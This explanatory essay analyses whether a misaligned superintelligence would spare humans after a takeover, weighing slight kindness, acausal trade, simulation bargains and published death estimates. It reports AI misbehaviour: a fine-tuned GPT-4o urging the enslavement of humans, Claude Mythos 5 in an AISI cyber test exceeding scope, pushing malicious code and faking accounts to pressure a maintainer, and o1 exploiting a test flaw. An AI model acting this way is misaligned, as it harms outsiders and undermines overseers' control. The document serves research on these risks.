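Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, doubts that an AI's kindness would stay directed at the people who now exist. He argues that a superintelligence would rethink its concepts as it learned more, and might decide that "existing", "weak" and "preference" were confused ideas, much as many modern people stopped caring what the gods want once they stopped believing in them. The AI might then care about all the minds that could exist, or about some idealized human it found more appealing than real ones. Habryka expects that, after enough reflection, he himself might give no special weight to beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

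Another LessWrong commenter used dogs as an everyday example. Many people who love dogs would also like them to be prettier, more obedient and less messy. With enough power, they might change dogs so much that they were no longer dogs. The commenter thought most people wouldn't do this to their friends, but that human friendship developed over a long history in which friends could resist each other, and humans could not resist a superintelligence.

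Christiano interprets Habryka's view as a claim about what humans would do with more time to think, and he doesn't believe they would eliminate 99% of their kindness towards existing beings. Greenblatt agrees. He says he might be willing to let copies of himself end if the resources could do more good elsewhere, partly because he already accepts that idea. But he would probably want to keep alive people who preferred not to die, and he expects most humans would too. Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness at the start of its self-improvement could foresee where its reasoning was leading and would take care to avoid a result that horrified it.

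This last reply works if the AI is already committed to existing people when it begins to revise itself, but not if it only ever had a vague liking for human-like things. In that case, a substitute would not horrify the AI, which might consider it an improvement.

### Training that continues after the AI becomes smart

The objection Christiano found most compelling is that evolution shaped human motives before humans were smart enough to work out what would help them reproduce, when rough instincts such as kindness served that purpose. Christiano thinks that if evolution had kept selecting as strongly after people became smart, they would eventually have become less kind. AI developers, by contrast, keep training their systems as the systems get smarter.

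He doesn't think this is conclusive, because it holds only if kindness is a disadvantage in the situations training covers. An AI doing accounts or proving theorems loses nothing by caring slightly about people. But he agrees that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability.

It's unclear how far such training would go. The pressure on a trait depends on how much the trait reduces the AI's reward. If harming strangers helps finish some training tasks, training could weaken a strong reluctance to harm them. As the reluctance weakened, it would interfere less often and the pressure to remove it would fade, so a trillionth of it might survive. But if the AI's concern for people were a single habit that either operated or didn't, training might remove it altogether.

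A LessWrong commenter argued that competing AIs would keep producing successors, that those best at seizing resources would spread, and that tiny amounts of caring would be especially likely to disappear in the process. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cared mostly about its long-run power would do whatever it needed to keep that power, so slight kindness need not put it at a disadvantage. He made an exception for extreme competition, but he expects AIs to reach some agreement before competition becomes that extreme.

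### What language models choose when researchers ask them

Most of the 2023 debate was about minds in general. A later commenter pointed out that the first very powerful AIs would probably grow out of language models rather than be drawn at random from all possible minds. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are then trained further to be helpful and harmless. Researchers can test these models, though most of their tests were not designed to measure slight kindness.

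In *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper from the Center for AI Safety, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a set of numerical values that would explain the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single scale of values fitted them better. The researchers also used this method to calculate exchange rates between human lives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

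Those ratios are tiny for the question of survival, though they are alarming in an assistant that millions of people use. Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an AI's concern for humans would be a trillion times weaker than its other concerns, and a model that discounts some lives by a factor of ten is very far from that. If a superintelligence retained anything like GPT-4o's values, it would have ample reason to keep people alive.

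The model was only answering questions, which weakens this evidence. It gave up nothing by choosing to save lives, and having to pick one outcome from each pair may exaggerate very weak preferences. Its answers might reflect the character its developers trained it to play, and might not predict what it would do with real power.

### How quickly a model's values can change

*Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, shows how easily further training can change that character. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some of its answers recommended that AIs enslave humans. The hostility didn't appear when the researchers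 trained on the same flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, so the code alone was not responsible. The model seems to have generalized from examples of an assistant acting against the user.

The experiment bears on Christiano's point about messy preferences. If an AI's motives were thousands of independent pieces, training it to write bad code should have changed little besides its coding. The result suggests that in language models many motives can change together, as if they belonged to one character. That weakens the case for expecting a little kindness to arise by chance. It also means that if the dominant character is kind, its kindness may extend to situations that its training didn't cover.

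The change can be reversed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic" persona and helped produce the misalignment. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour. This is reassuring for developers who notice the problem in time. A superintelligence, however, would learn from far more than a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so its training could change its behaviour for better or worse.

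### The cyber test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that models under test had acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test conditions were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, which is a standard kind of security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's models, went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

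Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempts by the models to hack outsiders. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted. AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet, and at first it did not know how well they understood that they were acting in the real world.

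Mythos 5 might have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise. To find out, the institute's researchers ran the model through simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for this. In many of the situations where Mythos 5 attacked, it would say, if the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

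The model's actions didn't match its answers, which weakens any inference from the stated choices in Mazeika's study. A model can correctly answer that an action would hurt someone and still take that action in the middle of a task.

But the incident is weak evidence that Mythos 5 lacked slight kindness. The attack was a possible way to complete the exercise, and Christiano's slightly kind AI would also harm people when that helped it achieve another goal. The test showed that concern for a stranger did not reliably outweigh a fairly trivial goal, which is worrying for the takeover period, when killing people might be useful. It leaves open what the same model would do if it had already won and could spare people while giving up almost nothing.

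In an older case of the same kind, from 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a security exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found another mistake in the testing setup, started the missing machine itself and told it to print the answer. Nobody was harmed, and nothing suggests that o1 disliked anyone. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that training on hard problems makes AIs more tenacious. A tenacious AI can still be slightly kind, but it will find people in its way more often.

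### From these tests to a superintelligence

Testers first have to know whether the model is behaving as it would outside a test. AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" and says they are harder than tests of ability because they have to establish what a model will do, not just what it can do. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed exercise, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret, since a model that believes no real people are involved may be less dangerous than it looks. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of alignment failures.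 They also warn that models which give invalid justifications for their actions could be harder to monitor.

The preference at issue is also far too small for experiments of this kind to measure. In a test with 43 runs, researchers would probably miss a motive that changed the outcome once in a thousand runs, and a motive with a weight of a trillionth would change nothing unless all other considerations balanced almost exactly. Researchers could offer a model choices in which helping people would not hinder its other goals. If it reliably helped, that would be some evidence of kindness, but it would not show how the model would interpret people's wishes if it had the power to remake the world.

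That change in power is the main reason Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to present behaviour. They accept that an AI's values may produce very humane behaviour in training, and say this is already happening. But a superintelligence would have options that no chatbot has. The outcome an AI likes best might include flourishing people when it chooses from one set of options, but not when it chooses from a much wider one.

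Behaviour alone can't establish what a superintelligence would want, but the tests have some bearing on the disagreement with Christiano. Language models have learned human ideas about kindness in great detail, and their stated choices favour human life by a wide margin. This makes it hard to be nearly certain that no trace of such a preference would carry over to a superintelligence. However, a small amount of bad training can turn a model's expressed values against people, and its stated concern for them may not determine how it acts. The evidence supports moderate confidence in slight kindness, but it is very uncertain whether people would like the form it took.

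### Active hostility

If an AI's tiny preferences can decide whether people live, a tiny preference against people matters as much as one for them. In the 2023 exchange, one commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of some nastier human motive, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or exercising arbitrary power over others. Christiano's argument from messy preferences seems to apply equally to those motives.

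Very small preferences could decide whether an AI kills everyone. Suppose killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by one part in 60 billion, and the AI gives people's survival a weight of one part in a billion. It would spare them. If it also gave their deaths a weight of two parts in a billion, it would kill them, even though neither preference was large enough to affect anything else it did.

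Christiano accepts that an AI might have preferences about humans that conflict with their survival, such as simply not liking them very much. But he thinks spite is much less likely in AIs than in humans. People may have evolved spite because a reputation for revenge protected them, whereas an AI gains nothing from being spiteful in training. If it made threats, it would probably do so as a means to an end. The commenter suggested that spite might still arise if developers trained AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or tried to give them a sense of justice that included a wish to punish.

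Emergent misalignment is another way an AI could become hostile to people, one Christiano did not consider in 2023. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code, and it also became hostile to people, although they never rewarded it for that. This presumably happened because human writing contains many characters who are malicious in several ways at once. So a motive can appear even when it is useless in training. A misaligned AI may also be one whose training has gone wrong in some way, which makes hostility a greater concern than it would be for an ordinary chatbot.

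There is still reason to expect more kindness than spite. Developers put a lot of effort into making models helpful and almost none into making them cruel, and models learn from the writing of people who mostly want others to live. But this doesn't make the chance of hostility negligible. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says one way a takeover could be deadly is that AIs might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

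A hostile AI might also keep some humans alive, for example because it enjoyed having power over them. The commenter who raised the problem said that, from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone rather than act on whatever mixture of preferences it had about them. He worried that readers of Christiano's argument would picture every takeover without mass death as a small utopia. Christiano did not think misaligned AI accounted for most of the risk of enormous future suffering. But he agreed that slight kindness and human survival were only loosely connected, because an AI's other preferences could outweigh its kindness, and because other parties might give it a reason to spare people it cared nothing about. He considered reasons from other parties more important than kindness.

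## Arguments that others would pay an AI to keep humans alive

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone offered it something in return. The offer could be small, because keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources of a patient AI without rivals. It might come from humans, aliens, whoever runs a simulation that the AI suspects it is in, or civilizations the AI will never meet. Christiano and Greenblatt take even the strangest of these possibilities seriously. Soares doubts most of them, though he gave up one objection after a long argument in 2024.

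### What people could sell

The usual hope for trade rests on the law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. But if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

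This shows that trading is better than not trading, but Freedonia could also conquer Sylvania. Trading saves Freedonia only one hour. If taking over Sylvania's farmland would save it two hours, and Sylvania couldn't fight back, Freedonia would be better off conquering than trading. A superintelligence would be in Freedonia's position, and people's land, sunlight and atoms would probably be worth more to it than their work.

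People would also have to be the cheapest supplier of whatever they sold. Yudkowsky compares trading with a superintelligence to selling Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 of enjoyment from it, he can buy a cookie for less elsewhere. Soares makes a similar point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he says that humans keep cows partly because humans can't yet rearrange a cow's parts into something more useful. He expects an AI to take people apart once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

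Shulman replied in the comments that Soares had left out other practical reasons to keep people alive, such as their value to science and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond if it killed humans. He thought these reasons mattered because sparing people would use so few resources. The scientific value might not last, since an AI could eventually finish studying people or work from records, but the possible response of other powerful beings is harder to dismiss.

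### Aliens who would buy humans

An AI that spreads through space might eventually meet aliens, and some of them might care what happened to the species that built it. If the AI expected such aliens to trade it something valuable for living humans, it would have a reason to keep some alive.

The AI might have to wait a long time for aliens to pay it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have taken Earth. Even if the AI and the aliens both expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years.

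A patient AI could accept that, but it would want to preserve what it planned to sell using as few resources as possible. If the aliens would pay for brain scans, the AI could scan everyone, kill them and store the data. Soares finds this quite plausible, but he thinks it is still fair to say the AI killed everyone. The AI would have a reason to keep people alive only if the buyers insisted on people who had never died.

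A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research saw only a 5% to 10% chance that trade with aliens of any kind would give an AI a reason to spare people. The aliens would have to be sad that humans in particular were gone, even if a trillion happy beings lived elsewhere. This is a good reason to think most aliens wouldn't pay, but a few rich buyers might be enough.

### Simulators who test AIs

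The AI might also worry that its world is a test. Matolcsi gives a detailed version of this idea, which he traces to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In Matolcsi's version, humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, settles much of the universe, and then runs many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. The simulations are realistic enough to fool an AI that is only just able to take over the world.

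When a misaligned AI seizes power in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does. To pass their test, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people alone. Before it becomes smart enough to work out whether its world is real, it must also change its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, whereas an AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

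Now suppose a misaligned AI takes over the real world. It can't tell whether its world is real or one of the simulations. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. An AI that simply wanted as many planets as possible should therefore spare Earth if it thought the chance of being in such a simulation was above 1 in 11. It might later become sure that its world was real, but by then it would already have changed its code.

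A payment of ten planets would not be enough for an AI that lost whole galaxies through delay. Matolcsi proposes that the simulators find out how much a particular AI expects to lose and offer it considerably more. He thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families that humanity would devote one ten-millionth of its resources to this payment.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could fill them with young AIs that were free to pursue their own goals, so that its younger self would no longer expect humans to be running the test. If AIs won far more often than humans, they could run far more simulations. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the rewards, and that some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, while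 an AI that valued every planet equally would not.

Soares made the more basic objection that the number of simulations does not matter, because simulators who run a trillion copies of an AI have no more planets to offer than simulators who run one. An AI trying to fill reality with paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, should compare the total number each choice would produce. Soares thinks an AI that cared instead about how well its copies did would treat the scheme as a threat and ignore it. Matolcsi denies that it is a threat, because he wants even the AIs that fail to be better off than if nobody had created them.

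Greenblatt agrees with Soares that counting copies is a mistake, but he thinks the payment could work without simulations if the payers can predict accurately what the AI would do. Matolcsi would still run simulations, because the first AI to take over might not reason as carefully as Soares and Greenblatt expect. But he accepts that a less careful AI might also prefer the planet it already controls to a reward from simulators it has never seen.

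### Payment from worlds where humanity succeeds

Without the simulations, Matolcsi's proposal is a form of acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by acting on predictions of one another. The AI's trading partner could be humanity itself. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches in which different things happen. Humans might build an aligned AI in some branches and lose control of AI in others.

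The winners in one branch could decide to spend some of their resources on the goals of AIs in other branches, but only AIs that spared the people who made them. They would study how such AIs come about and work out which ones would spare people. An AI in a losing branch would work out that the winners probably exist and have this policy, and it would spare people because that got it more of what it wanted across all the branches. No messages or materials would pass between the branches. If the AI wanted paperclips, for example, the winners would make some in their own branch in return for the AI keeping humans alive in its branch.

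Humans and the AI can both gain from a trade because they value resources differently. Many people would give up ten distant planets to save everyone on one Earth, while the AI would rather have ten planets than one. The trade works only if the AI cares about what happens in other branches. If it only wanted paperclips in its own branch, the humans who control other branches would have nothing to offer it.

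Soares gave a simple condition for accepting such an offer, and it can be written slightly more fully. Let s be the share of worlds in which the payers succeed, and suppose AIs take over in all the rest. Let f be the fraction of their resources that the payers offer, and c the fraction of its resources that an AI loses by sparing people. The AIs gain overall if

s × f > (1 − s) × c

Greenblatt suggested, as a conservative guess, that evolved life ends up with 1% of all resources and offers a millionth of that share to save other species. The offer is then one part in 100 million of all resources. If an AI loses one part in 60 billion by delaying its expansion for a month, the offer is about 600 times what is needed to make up for the loss.

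The condition also gives the smallest fraction that the payers would have to offer to make up for a month's delay.

| Share of worlds where the payers succeed | Smallest fraction they must offer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 600 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 100 billion | more than they have |

Soares thought the survivors would have trouble knowing what to offer as payment, because they would not know which kind of AI had killed their counterparts. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that the survivors could pick AIs at random, in proportion to how often people build each kind. Each AI's goals would then receive their share of the payments somewhere.

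Soares answered that the survivors would waste nearly all of the offered resources on AIs that seemed plausible but that nobody had ever built. He and Matolcsi began to arrange a $100 bet on the question, to be decided by judges, but Soares conceded that this argument was wrong before they had settled the terms. The survivors could, for instance, wait until a nearby alien species was about to launch a misaligned AI and make the offer to that AI. Soares still thought that the scheme amounted to selling humans to aliens.

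### How rare success might be

The table shows that the argument depends heavily on the share of branches in which humanity succeeds, and a person's credence in success may be a poor guide to that share. Someone who hasn't looked at a coin under a cup will say that heads is 50% likely, even though the coin shows the same face in nearly every branch that has split off since it landed. Soares thinks alignment may be like this. If success depended on 75 quantum coin flips all landing right, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed, and the survivors there could not buy even one star for humans in the other branches, even with everything they owned.

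Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that small chance events must matter more than this, or working on AI safety would have little point. Quantum randomness helps decide who is born. If one good researcher lowers the chance of a takeover by one in 10 billion over a career, then whether that person was conceived would change that chance by far more than one part in 4 × 10²².

Soares explained that his figure applied to branches that split off just before the disaster. He agreed that 75 coin flips could change a great deal if the branches split 50 years earlier. But he argued that the people in those branches would be different people, with a huge number of other doomed worlds to care about. The people most likely to care about us in particular are in branches that split off recently, and they would mostly be dead too.

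Matolcsi and Greenblatt's reply makes the most extreme figures hard to believe, but it doesn't show that success is common enough for the trade to work. If only one world in 10 billion succeeded, the winners would have to offer a sixth of everything they had, and Greenblatt accepted that a trade would be difficult at those odds. Offering a millionth of what they had would be enough only if at least one world in 60,000 succeeded.

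### Insurance between civilizations

Greenblatt answered this problem by bringing in other species. He imagined three inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of an AI takeover. Each agrees that, if it avoids a takeover, it will use up to a thousandth of its resources to save the others, provided they would have done the same. If the three outcomes are independent, there is only a one in eight chance that all three planets are taken over, so the chance that a given planet's people die falls from 50% to 12.5%. If all three outcomes depend on the same facts about how hard alignment is, the agreement is useless, because either no planet needs help or none can give it.

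Soares doubted that competent civilizations would sign up. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who wants to join an insurance pool after developing a tumour the size of a grapefruit. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, and so would everyone else, because nobody yet knew who would smoke. Some decision theories recommend keeping an agreement that one would have wanted to make before knowing the outcome. Greenblatt expected that more than one in 1,000 civilizations in a position like ours would avoid a takeover, even if alignment is very hard. By the condition above, each of them would need to offer only about one part in 60 million.

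Soares thought successful civilizations would find better uses for the resources they set aside for insurance. They might, for example, insure themselves against one of their own rogue groups launching an AI too early. Greenblatt eventually agreed that outsiders were more likely to save humans out of kindness than as part of an insurance scheme, though he still thought insurance could matter.

### Evidential cooperation

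Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) starts from the idea that the universe may be large enough to contain many agents who reason in similar ways. If one of them decides to do something small to promote the others' values, that is evidence that the others will decide the same. People sometimes reason this way about voting, treating their own decision to vote as evidence that like-minded people will vote too. ECL doesn't require a payment or a prediction about any particular AI.

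Suppose an AI is deciding whether to give up one part in 60 billion of its resources to spare humans. It believes that, if it does, the probability that similar agents elsewhere will do it favours worth a millionth of its universe is higher by one in 1,000. The expected gain is one part in a billion, or 60 times what it gives up. An AI that considered only what its choice would cause would see no gain, because nothing it does on Earth can affect those distant agents.

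Christiano wrote in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that ECL seemed enough to make an AI care "a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilization. Soares answered that ECL looked like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he examined it closely, but he had not yet written out his reasons. An obvious weak point is that the civilizations that care about human survival may reason very differently from a misaligned AI, in which case the AI's choice would be little evidence of theirs.

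James Faville, who commented on Matolcsi's post, guessed that something like ECL had a 15% chance of saving humanity, and that insurance had a 30% chance if nothing requiring fewer resources had worked. The reader of Greenblatt's notes gave acausal trade with successful humans about a 1% chance. Neither used a formal model, and the estimates differ too much to rely on any of them.

### Whether anyone would choose to pay

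Even if successful civilizations had the resources to save others, they might not want to. Soares thinks that one large universe full of happy people may be more than twice as good as two half as large, in which case successful civilizations would be worse off trading away part of theirs. They might also prefer to recreate dead people in their own universe rather than trade with a distant AI to keep them alive. Matolcsi acknowledges that anyone who thinks value simply grows with resources should see his offer of ten planets for one as a bad trade, but he would make it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

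Matolcsi also wanted people to promise now that they would pay the AI later. Wei Dai, who has written extensively about decision theory, doubted that anyone could make such a promise binding. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep the promise if it took only one hundred-millionth of his money. Dai answered that a rich adult would hardly notice so small a sum, but a future utilitarian might think of all the happy lives that the same share of a universe could support.

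But only a few people would need to pay. If the winners divided the universe equally among 8 billion people, 80 of them would own one hundred-millionth of it. If humans and AIs won equally often, one person's share would pay for a month's delay more than seven times over. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that nearly everyone might have better uses for the money, but that it could still be enough if a tiny fraction of people paid. This seems the best reply to the worry that future people will lose interest. It helps less if humans win so rarely that each winner has many thousands of doomed worlds to save.

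Other bidders could interfere. Soares imagines another AI offering two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. Matolcsi thinks few of them would want Earth in particular, and Greenblatt points out that uploaded minds can be copied, so an AI could sell the same ones to many buyers. But Greenblatt also mentions that some bidders might pay an AI to harm people in order to threaten someone else. He considers this unlikely, but the victims might be worse off than if they had died.

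Timing is also a problem. The AI would sacrifice the most by sparing people during and just after its takeover, when it might not yet be able to predict what distant civilizations would do. Those civilizations would know this, so they might have no reason to base their payments on its early choices. An AI unsure whether anyone would pay could scan people's brains, kill them and decide later. And no plausible reward would outweigh a better chance of taking over the world. Matolcsi expects that an AI that accepted his argument would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but might still bomb the United States if that helped it win.

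Soares's last complaint was that humans would deserve little credit if aliens rescued them. He compared them to a child who watches a firefighter carry someone out of a burning building and says he would do the same. Matolcsi thought the comparison failed if the rescuers were humans from another branch, because their decision to pay would be closely linked to ours. Whether the payment is charity or trade makes no difference to the people rescued, but it matters somewhat to a forecast, because charity depends only on what the rescuers happen to value.

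### What survival might look like

Matolcsi would pay an AI ten planets to let people go on living on Earth, raising children and trying to improve things, while it did only what was necessary to prevent their extinction. He would deduct from this for everyone the AI killed during the takeover. He would pay only two planets if it left just a small free population, or if it killed everyone physically but ran their minds on computers and his advisers were sure that the copies were conscious. He would pay up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. He thinks the AI could guess well enough what he wants, since he is mostly asking it to leave people alone.

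Soares expects something much stranger, and in 2023 he mentioned an alien zoo, a small future on an asteroid that the AI had turned into a computer, and perhaps a star if people were lucky. Some aliens might buy human minds out of kindness, but he thinks others would have reasons unlike human ones.

Survivors need not be poor or confined to one planet. Shulman thought an AI could give people a small share of its resources, without limiting their technology or keeping them in the solar system, and lose little by doing so. Greenblatt thought a trade might leave humans in control of the whole solar system. People whom an AI had sold as stored minds would have much less control over their future, because the buyer would decide whether to revive them and what kind of lives they had.

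## Published estimates of human survival after a takeover

Only a handful of people have published a probability that humans would survive an AI takeover, and their estimates range from almost zero to 80% or more. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what an AI would do, and partly because "survival" can mean either that the human species continues or that most people alive today do. A takeover that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would still leave 80 million alive. In the formula for the loss from a takeover, q is the chance of extinction alone, so an estimate of how many people would die doesn't directly give a value for q.

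### The estimates and what they measure

In 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and the probability that most humans die because of one at 11%, which implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people. The comparison is inexact because the 11% covers only the first ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete, though he expected nearly all the takeover risk to fall in those years. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he likewise said the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was more like 50% than 99%.

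Greenblatt has changed his numbers several times. In a 2023 comment on the same post, he gave a 50% chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99% of people. He expected it to kill everyone in two thirds of those cases, which makes extinction about 33% likely. When another commenter asked why the 50% was so high, he said he now felt closer to a third. He later edited the comment to give a 40% chance that more than half of people die and a 20% chance that more than 99% do. In September 2025, in his notes for Redwood Research, he put extinction at about 25% and expected deaths at about 50%. The 50% is an average over all the ways a takeover could go, not a prediction that half of humanity would die.

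MacAskill is more optimistic. In the discussion under Hutchinson's post in May 2026, he put the chance that the species survives past 2100 if humans are disempowered above 50%, and possibly at 80% or more. But disempowerment includes gentler events than the takeovers Greenblatt has in mind, and MacAskill thinks people would feel fairly happy about most of them.

At the other extreme, Soares and Yudkowsky write in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. They give no figure, and they say the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. John Clark Levin, who writes about AI on LessWrong, is closer to their view than to MacAskill's. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), he puts expected deaths given a takeover at about 89%.

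| Author and date | Event, if a takeover happens | Chance or share |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | More than half of humans die because of it | about 50% (11% ÷ 22%) |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | The AI kills more than 99% of people | 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | The AI kills everyone | about 33% |
| Greenblatt, later edit | The AI kills more than half of people | 40% |
| Greenblatt, later edit | The AI kills more than 99% of people | 20% |
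| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Every human is dead within 300 years because of it | about 25% |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Expected share of people who die | about 50% |
| MacAskill, May 2026 | The species continues past 2100 (given disempowerment) | over 50%, perhaps 80% or more |
| Levin, 2026 | Expected share of people who die | about 89% |
| Soares and Yudkowsky, supplement to their 2025 book | The AI kills everyone | overwhelmingly likely, no figure |

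The same future can count as death in one row and survival in another. For example, an AI might let everyone live out a natural lifespan but allow no further generations. Greenblatt explicitly excluded such cases from his count of killings in his 2023 comment. Under his 2025 definition they would count as extinction, because everyone would be dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover. The rise in his extinction estimate, from at most 20% after the edit to 25% in 2025, may therefore not mean he became more pessimistic.

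Soares counts it as death if the AI stores people's brains and sells them to aliens. In his 2023 figures, Greenblatt did not count this as death if someone later revived the people. Under his 2025 definition, it depends on whether they would accept what had happened after thinking about it. Soares said in 2023 that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he also counted it as killing people if the AI replaced them with an improved imitation.

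### How Greenblatt reaches 25% and 50%

Greenblatt explains his reasoning in enough detail for others to check it. He considers three ways people could die: industrial growth could make Earth unlivable, the AI could want them dead, or the AI could kill them while seizing power.

He starts with industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone would pay it. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or in a race. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is

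0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, and the result rises to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which brings it to roughly 75%. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. He doesn't derive this figure, but it equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone.

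Hostility adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. Finally, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the three causes are independent, the overall chance of extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

Greenblatt gives about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he thinks about 35% of people die, so expected deaths are

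0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

The 35% fits his other figures. They imply that, without extinction, industrial growth would kill about 17% of people on average, the takeover about 21% and hostility perhaps 3%. Allowing for overlap, these come to about 36%.

### The inputs that matter most

The estimate of extinction depends mainly on the chance that the AI has any motive to spare people. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog agreed with the structure of the argument but put this chance at no more than 10% to 15%, with only 1% for motives that come from training. If an AI with no motive always kills everyone, replacing Greenblatt's 85% with the commenter's figure raises the chance of extinction from 22% to about 90%. No other disagreement has such a large effect. Raising the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction from 5% to 20% would raise the total only to 35%, and doubling the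 figure for hostility would raise it to 26%.

Expected deaths are more sensitive to violence during the takeover. If the takeover killed half of all people on average, rather than a quarter, expected deaths would rise from about 50% to about two thirds, even if the chance of extinction stayed the same.

Greenblatt later said more about where the 85% comes from. In the comments on the LessWrong version of his notes for Redwood Research, he gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. That would pay for about six months' delay. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide a large enough incentive. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

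1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84

But the 75% assumes that the AI cares about trade with distant parties and that nobody pays it more for some other outcome. If those assumptions hold only half the time, the chance that at least one motive is present falls to 59%, and the chance of extinction roughly doubles to 46%. The two motives are also unlikely to be independent. Greenblatt agreed that if humans would not, on reflection, want to rescue people in other worlds, this would be evidence against both kindness in AIs and payment by others. Another commenter thought kindness was at most 25% likely to save people, and would put trade below 1% if he were sure of his reasoning.

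Greenblatt had become somewhat less hopeful by then. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of people from 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%. If the extinction figure covers industrial growth alone, as his earlier 15% did, his overall estimate for extinction would be about 32%, close to his original 2023 estimate. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

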